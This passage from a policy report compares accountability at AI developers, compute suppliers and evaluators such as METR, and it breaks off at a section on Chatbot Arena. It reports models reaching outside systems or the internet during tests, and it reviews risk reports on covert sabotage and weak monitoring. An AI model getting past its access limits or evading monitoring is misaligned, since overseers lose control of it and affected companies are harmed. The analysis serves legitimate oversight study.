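If the trust nominates somebody for the "designated" seat, one of its four, or removes that seat's occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains in a Reuters report.

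The designated seat matters more than the other three because without it the trust and the founders would choose three directors each. In a serious dispute between them, employees could decide who casts the deciding vote on the board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus similarly and concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees know more about the company's conduct than the trustees do, but many own shares in it, and the trust exists to give power to people who don't own shares.

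Anthropic's governance structure is hard to change. In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority needed would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Stokel-Walker writes that changes under the 2026 arrangements need substantial agreement among several parties. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make a quick takeover harder.

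Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of a defined set of votes for a year, and it must keep them throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, a tenth of the company would cost $150 billion. The required stake would cost somewhat less because some shares don't vote, but only a handful of institutions could afford it. The trustees, the company and the founders' share have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but it is supposed to restrain most of the people who hold those rights.

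Delaware law also lets holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance the three interests. However, the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could defend. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its public benefit. A customer or member of the public without shares can't use either route.

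### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial business. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated using the kind of charity supervision that had stopped the .org sale. After more than a year, the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state wouldn't object to a revised plan. OpenAI had signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before.

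The business is now a public benefit corporation too. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it but has much more control than that. The main conditions were:

- the foundation appoints and removes every director of the company
- safety comes before financial interests
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds
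- within a year, at least two foundation directors must not also sit on the company's board

The last condition is needed because a foundation can hardly supervise a company if the same people run both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the year was up. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Most of the other foundation directors still sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

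The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

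The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive is the best available evidence of how a power of removal works at an AI developer. ICANN's community has never used its power of removal, so the effect of using it is unknown. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the staff could threaten to leave and take their knowledge with them. The 2025 conditions clarify the foundation's rights, but staff can still make that threat. The committee's power to halt a single release may be more useful, since staff are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over a dismissed leader.

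The only parties to the Californian agreement are OpenAI and the state's Attorney General. If the foundation stopped supervising the company, a user could write to the Attorney General but would have no guarantee of a response.

### A developer without a trust or foundation

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, a conventional listed company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Alphabet has no outside trust that picks its directors and no charity committee that can stop a Gemini release.

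It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. Google held Carbon back from general use even though no trust required it to. Competition, reputation and the fear of lawsuits affect all three companies, and outsiders can't see when managers drop a plan because they expect a veto. The difference should matter most when caution becomes expensive. At Google, everyone who decides whether to accept the cost answers to Alphabet's shareholders, and ultimately to its founders.

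### Written limits that the developer can change

Each of the three developers publishes a safety framework that sets out the risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level of risk. Like ICANN's Mission clause, these frameworks put limits in writing before anyone has a reason to break them. But a developer can generally rewrite its framework by itself, while ICANN needs its community's approval to change the Mission.

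Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and this approval requirement is the clearest example. Popular AI notes that the trust otherwise has no authority over strategy or daily management.

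Requiring extra approval for that argument makes sense, because any developer could use it to justify almost anything as long as its rivals kept going. However, someone has to decide whether a case "relies heavily" on it. Sharma asks who makes sure the company obtains the approvals, and what happens if management, board and trust disagree. A simple improvement would be to send every risk report to the trust and let the trustees decide which ones need their consent.

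At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks under the company's Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can overrule that decision, but it needs enough information to judge when it should.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as an explanation of how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework remains in place for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping both is a sensible way to satisfy regulators without lowering the company's own standards to the legal minimum, but it probably also makes the stricter promises easier to drop than the ones the law requires.

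### Pauses, and staff who leave

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. An unreleased model had got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its controls and rewriting its safety rules, which it considered out of date.

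In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains its strongest models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

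OpenAI deserves credit for these pauses, because it stopped expensive work at a time of intense competition. They also exposed a gap in the 2025 conditions, because the foundation committee's most explicit power is to stop a release and both incidents involved models that were far from release. The new reviews take place at an earlier stage. If the committee took part in them and could refuse permission, its power would cover more of the period in which things have gone wrong.

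Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, so that they know whether they could afford to use their own safeguards. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. It could probably pay for a 90-day delay, but staying cautious for several years would be much harder as those bills came due.

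Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop development alone for long. OpenAI has called for international standards on when development should slow or stop, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joins. Their reluctance is reasonable, since a careful developer that stops may lose the lead to a careless one. But until such standards exist, each developer decides for itself whether its situation is serious enough to slow or stop.

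Some employees have concluded that they can't change this from inside. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

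Employees see evidence that trustees, shareholders and regulators don't, so their objections deserve attention. But two resignations can't show whether most other employees agreed. An employee can resign in protest only once, and the company then has one fewer internal critic. A better arrangement would let worried employees take evidence directly to the trust or the foundation's safety committee, and would require a written answer.

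### What the law now requires

Three laws give some of these promises legal force.

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Transparency in Frontier AI Act | RAISE Act, as amended | AI Act |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks; a voluntary code calls for a framework |
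| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to large developers of the most capable models. A developer in California can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. ICANN, by contrast, must consult the public before it changes a bylaw. The difference is significant for a model that might be on sale for only a few months.

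The American fines are also very small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of a longer investigation are probably better deterrents. The European fine could reach billions, and the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

California protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. In Europe, businesses that build on another developer's model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the EU AI Act. This is the closest these laws come to giving outsiders standing. But it wouldn't have helped a company that Google had refused to serve, because choosing one's customers doesn't break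 the Act.

### The missing complaint procedure

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Trust picks four of seven directors, and staff may decide one of those seats; founders control the other three | Foundation picks every director | Shareholders, with the founders holding most votes |
| Veto | Trust and board, on one kind of risk report | Foundation's safety committee, on releases | None outside the company |
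| Complaint | None for customers or the public; very large investors can sue over the trust | None for customers or the public, except to an attorney general | None for customers or the public |
| Remedy | New directors, or a court order to follow the trust agreement | A halted release, new directors, or state action | Whatever management or a court decides |
| Disclosure | Prospectus, trust agreement, yearly report on public benefit | Public conditions, but little about how the foundation uses its powers | A listed company's reports and a safety framework |

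The disclosure is weaker than it looks. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for example, the company assesses itself against five goals it chose, and the trust adds a closing commentary. The trustees would have more chance to disagree if they wrote the assessment themselves or commissioned it from someone else.

Of the accountability mechanisms compared here, developers have the least in place for complaints. ICANN's procedures are slow and its remedies weak, but a company that loses a domain can at least demand a reason and a review. A developer could offer the same to anyone whose access to a restricted model it denies or revokes. It would publish its criteria, give short reasons for each decision and have a different person review the decision within, say, two weeks.

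The main objection to giving refused applicants reasons and an appeal is security. A hostile applicant could learn from detailed reasons how to pass next time, and an appeal shouldn't force a developer to hand a dangerous model to somebody it distrusts. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence and tell the applicant only which criterion it had failed. The developer would withhold access until the review ended. This might delay a wrongly refused applicant by two weeks, but nobody can undo the harm if a wrongly accepted applicant misuses the model.

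## Companies that supply computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their models, but they own very little of the hardware the models run on. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a large supplier withdrew, a developer might have to limit its customers' use or stop training its next model. Smaller developers depend on many of the same suppliers and have much less bargaining power.

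### Chips, buildings and accounts

| Layer | Example | What it can refuse or ration | What it can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | New chips, and who gets them first | Very little after a sale, though it can stop software support |
| Data-centre owner | SpaceX, at its Colossus sites | Space and electricity | Power to the machines |
| Cloud seller | Amazon Web Services | New accounts and extra capacity | A customer's account, within minutes |

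Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so its power over customers lies mostly in whether it fills their next order. A cloud provider can stop work that is already running. Google designs its own chips, builds data centres and sells access to them.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so a few firms also buy much of the new supply.

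The supply of computing power is growing fast. By May 2026, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A customer who loses a supplier can turn to several others, unlike a registry that loses its place in the root, but this helps little if the others have no spare capacity.

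### How Microsoft cut off a military unit

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff what the company did next. The message from Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, describes these steps:

1. On 15 August Microsoft announced a review. Its standard terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.
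2. The reviewers read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records. They didn't open the customer's files, because the company's privacy rules forbid it.
3. They found support for parts of the report, including evidence about the customer's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.
4. In late September Microsoft told Israel's defence ministry that it was disabling particular subscriptions, and went over the decision with it. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

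The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft explained it publicly. But Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Smith said "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers", and he mentions no appeal.

Microsoft also took about six weeks from announcing the review to disabling the services. According to a later *Guardian* report carried by BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, the unit appeared to have moved its data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The notice and chance to answer that an honest customer needs also give a dishonest one time to leave. Microsoft's privacy rules made this harder to avoid because they kept it from checking some of what the newspaper's sources knew.

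### Anthropic's landlord

Nobody has publicly cut off a leading AI developer in this way, but Anthropic has signed a contract that would allow it. In early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing 80-fold on an annual basis, while it had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It was short of chips, so in May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company later filed with US regulators.

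| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side may first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Once the initial periods end, either company can leave without proving that the other did anything wrong, so there would be nothing to appeal. A split would probably hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. SpaceX told regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because chips were scarce. The same scarcity would make it hard for Anthropic to replace that capacity. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion,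 or about two and a half to four months' rent at the June price. Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more, so the cost is probably higher now.

SpaceX would suffer too, because by November it was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). When reports suggested that Anthropic might leave after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

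Musk has also claimed a much vaguer right, writing that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it is unclear whether the contract includes this right. If it does, the clause would need to define harm and set a standard of evidence, because almost any widely used model harms somebody. It would also need to name a judge other than Musk, since he runs a competitor.

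A provider can also lose the ability to serve a customer for reasons outside their contract. In July 2026 plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to shut down gas turbines that power Colossus 2, on the grounds that SpaceX lacked the necessary permits, as 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reports. In February of that year, after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so a ban that broad could have taken away most of Anthropic's computing power. The formal order was narrower, and in August a federal court ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

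### Leaving a provider

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spread its business among several suppliers and plans to set up its own data centres. But it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, more than four fifths of it from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Contracts like these give it a stronger claim to scarce chips but make it much harder to leave a supplier it distrusts.

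The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes switching cloud providers easier. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must normally complete the move within 30 days of the notice period ending. If it can show that this is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. It has to keep the service running in the meantime. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch itself, although a customer who leaves a fixed-term contract early may still owe a penalty.

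These rules mainly help customers who choose to leave. They don't guarantee a new provider for a customer that is being expelled, because no rival has to accept it or hold chips ready for it. They may still help a business with a modest amount of data, but a developer that needs 300,000 chips would also have to find a provider with that many available.

### Suppliers that invest and compete

Google held about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026, under an agreement that caps its stake at 15% (Fortune, 2026). Amazon marked up the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in one quarter, AllMind reports. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nvidia is supporting debt that pays for OpenAI's data centres and is reportedly building models that would compete with Anthropic's, according to Morningstar's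 *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

These investors don't necessarily control the developers. Anthropic's prospectus shows that its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". An investor also has a good reason not to cut off computing power to a company it partly owns. Amazon, for example, would damage the value of the shares it holds.

The greater risk may be to other developers. When chips are short, a provider has a financial reason to serve the developer it owns shares in before an unrelated start-up. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this, but outsiders can't see the order in which providers serve customers. A provider that competes with its customers also learns how many chips they use and when, which could reveal that a rival has begun training a large model.

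ICANN's bylaws prevent a similar conflict by forbidding it to act as a registry or registrar. Applying that rule to computing power would mean separating Google's cloud business from its model developers, who benefit from chips designed in the same company. That seems too drastic for a problem nobody has documented. It would be less disruptive for providers to publish how they allocate scarce capacity, let an auditor check the queue, and keep customers' usage data away from staff who build competing models.

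### Identifying customers and reporting large training runs

Some AI policy researchers want providers to check who their large customers are and tell the government about very large training runs, much as banks identify customers and report suspicious payments. A provider could tell from its billing records, without reading a customer's files, whether the customer had rented enough capacity for such a run. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. California's law on advanced models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand H100s would take about 290 days to reach that threshold, and a hundred thousand would take about a month.

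A provider's report of how much computing power a customer used wouldn't show what the customer did with it, since a developer can serve users and train models on the same chips. A customer could also split the work between two providers, neither of which would see the total, so reports would need to go to one agency that could combine them.

American efforts to make cloud providers identify their customers have mostly stalled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement rested on a 2021 order, and the training reports on a later one that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not made the rule final by early 2026. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required providers to identify anyone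 renting enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's computing. The EU requires developers, rather than cloud providers, to notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Identifying customers is a fairly modest request, and providers already have to check them against sanctions lists. Enforcement is much more serious, because a mistaken shutdown could ruin a business before a court heard the case. If governments want providers to enforce public policy, five protections seem necessary:

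- a public authority writes the grounds for a cut-off, and the provider can't add its own under the same powers
- the customer receives written reasons and the main evidence
- the customer gets notice, unless waiting would risk serious harm
- somebody outside the company reviews an emergency suspension within days and can order the provider to lift it
- the provider publishes how many customers it cuts off and how many of those decisions the reviewer reverses

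The power to issue orders matters because ICANN's panels can only make recommendations, and a developer that waited as long as the applicants for .web would be out of business before its dispute was resolved. EU law requires a small part of the list. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting companies must give reasons if they suspend a customer over content that breaks their terms, but only online platforms must also offer an internal appeal.

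Liability is harder to get right. A provider that has to pay for every mistaken suspension will hesitate to act, while one that is penalized only for missing a danger will suspend too many customers. The law could protect a provider from liability if it follows the procedure in good faith, and require the government to compensate suspended customers who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

### Could computing power have an emergency operator?

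ICANN has a way to keep a top-level domain working if its registry fails. Registries for generic domains must regularly deposit a copy of their registration data with an independent company, which holds it in escrow for ICANN to use if the registry fails. ICANN also contracts with emergency back-up operators that already run registries. If a domain's servers are down for four hours in a week, or its registration system for 24 hours, ICANN can temporarily hand the domain to one of these operators. Registries that applied in 2012 also had to set aside enough money for about three years of basic service.

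ICANN first used a back-up operator in December 2017, when Nominet took over .wed. The procedure worked, but the domain had only a few dozen names, so the handover didn't show how well it would work on a larger scale.

Copying a model is relatively easy for an AI developer. Two terabytes of weights would take less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and ten petabytes of training data would take about nine days over a 100-gigabit connection. A developer can keep its own encrypted copies in a second location, so it has little need for an escrow company, which would also give thieves another target.

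The main difficulty is keeping replacement chips in reserve. An established registry can add a small domain to its existing servers, but holding replacements ready for everything Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost about $37 billion a year at the contract price. Chips also aren't fully interchangeable. SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

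A large developer can use the computing power it devotes to research as a cheaper reserve. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If it lost a major supplier, it could probably keep its products working by pausing research and using those chips to serve customers. Regulators could require developers to test this switch every year. EU rules already require banks to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers.

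Smaller companies don't have research chips to spare, so a shared reserve would suit them better. If the five largest owners still hold about 71% of the world's capacity, 1% of their chips would be roughly 140,000 H100 equivalents. That is only an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but it could keep many start-ups or hospitals running for a few months. The chips wouldn't have to sit idle, because cloud companies already sell discounted capacity that they can take back at short notice.

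## Organisations that evaluate AI models

It is hard to judge whether a developer should release a model, or whether a cloud company should cut it off, without knowing what the model can do. The developer has most of that knowledge. A few outside organisations check it, but they usually need the developer's cooperation, and most can do little about a bad result except publish it.

| | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may block publication | What follows from a bad result |
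| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Taxpayers | The developer, usually by agreement, for unreleased models | The government, and often the developer for its secrets | A warning to the developer and to ministers |
| Non-profits, such as METR | Mostly donors | The developer | The developer, to an extent that depends on the contract | Criticism, and sometimes a rewritten report |
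| Commercial testers, such as Gray Swan | Clients, including developers | The client, or nobody if the model is on sale | The client, for work it ordered | A fix before release, or bad publicity |
| Leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena | Investors and developers | The developer, for unreleased models | The leaderboard's owner | A lower rank |
| Licensed certifiers (proposed) | Probably developers | The developer, as a condition of certification | Whoever the law names | Loss of legal protection |

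METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. Not taking payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which ICANN has because it depends on fees from the firms it contracts with. But METR still needs developers to give it access.

Outside evaluators can help to cause incidents as well as uncover them. In four incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all the tests, and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth while assembling transcripts that METR had asked for, when it noticed a set that the search had missed.

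### What METR saw, and why it half agreed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm was unlikely to result from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its main claims were that the models probably couldn't do great damage covertly, that they were very unlikely to have a severe hidden tendency to try, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did.

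METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. A year earlier, METR could also use internal documents, written answers and interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

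Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

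Because capabilities keep growing, it matters why a model is safe. If its training worked, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it can't do much harm, that conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. METR published its conclusion more than three months after the date it applied to, which is a long time at the current pace of development.

METR had reached a similar split verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for having too few respondents and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the claim on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that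 the model had automated any key field. That is a sensible way to estimate risk, but nobody can use it before a release, when there is no public record to draw on.

Anthropic prepared a revised report in response to the May review, but METR couldn't require a revision, delay a model or send the matter to anyone who could. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is better placed to act. It could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

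### More access, more redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious about what they write, although this review was critical.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that the six-person team has company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto its risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, but METR can disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

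METR used that right almost immediately. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

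The lightweight review was therefore published in full, while the public saw much less of the evidence behind the deep one. This may be hard to avoid, because an evaluator with more access sees more trade secrets. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is also respectable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the risk worse. But Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy and decides what to withhold. A third party who could see the evidence and rule on disputed cuts would help.

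The deeper access revealed something outsiders couldn't have found. The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

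Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal capacity for publishing much more (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She writes that the science of AI risks is too young for evaluators to simply "verify" companies' claims. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists disagree with the evaluators, rival developers copy good practices, and everyone see which evaluators are too friendly to companies. She concedes that secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. For example, METR didn't publish its prompts for an investigation she worked on.

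### Is METR independent enough?

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this kind of access in September 2026, he compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

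The point about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor has legal powers that the bank cannot take away. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but that pledge is also voluntary. If METR became a serious obstacle, Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement.

The social ties are also a concern, but METR's published work is evidence that they have not made it reluctant to criticise. METR has told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring looked weak and that it may have crossed a threshold. Nobody has tested whether METR would say that a model was too dangerous when billions of dollars depended on the release. In all of the Anthropic reviews described here, METR ultimately agreed that the overall risk was low.

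Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Unlike METR, Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, though it doesn't depend on Anthropic because it is a very large company with many other clients.

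### OpenAI and the FrontierMath answers

An evaluator can lose credibility even if it never alters a result. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by professional mathematicians. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but about 50 of them. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who would have access to them.

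Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on an earlier set of problems, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

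Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems, which can be used to check for cheating. If a model does much better on the other problems, its developer may have trained on the answers. But the check is weak with so few problems. For a model that solves a quarter of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points, so a developer could get a useful boost from the answers without being detected.

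When Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and kept 20 of the solutions to itself. This was a clear improvement, but OpenAI still had most of the solutions and its competitors had none.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project in Berkeley, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes produce a score for each model, much like a chess rating.

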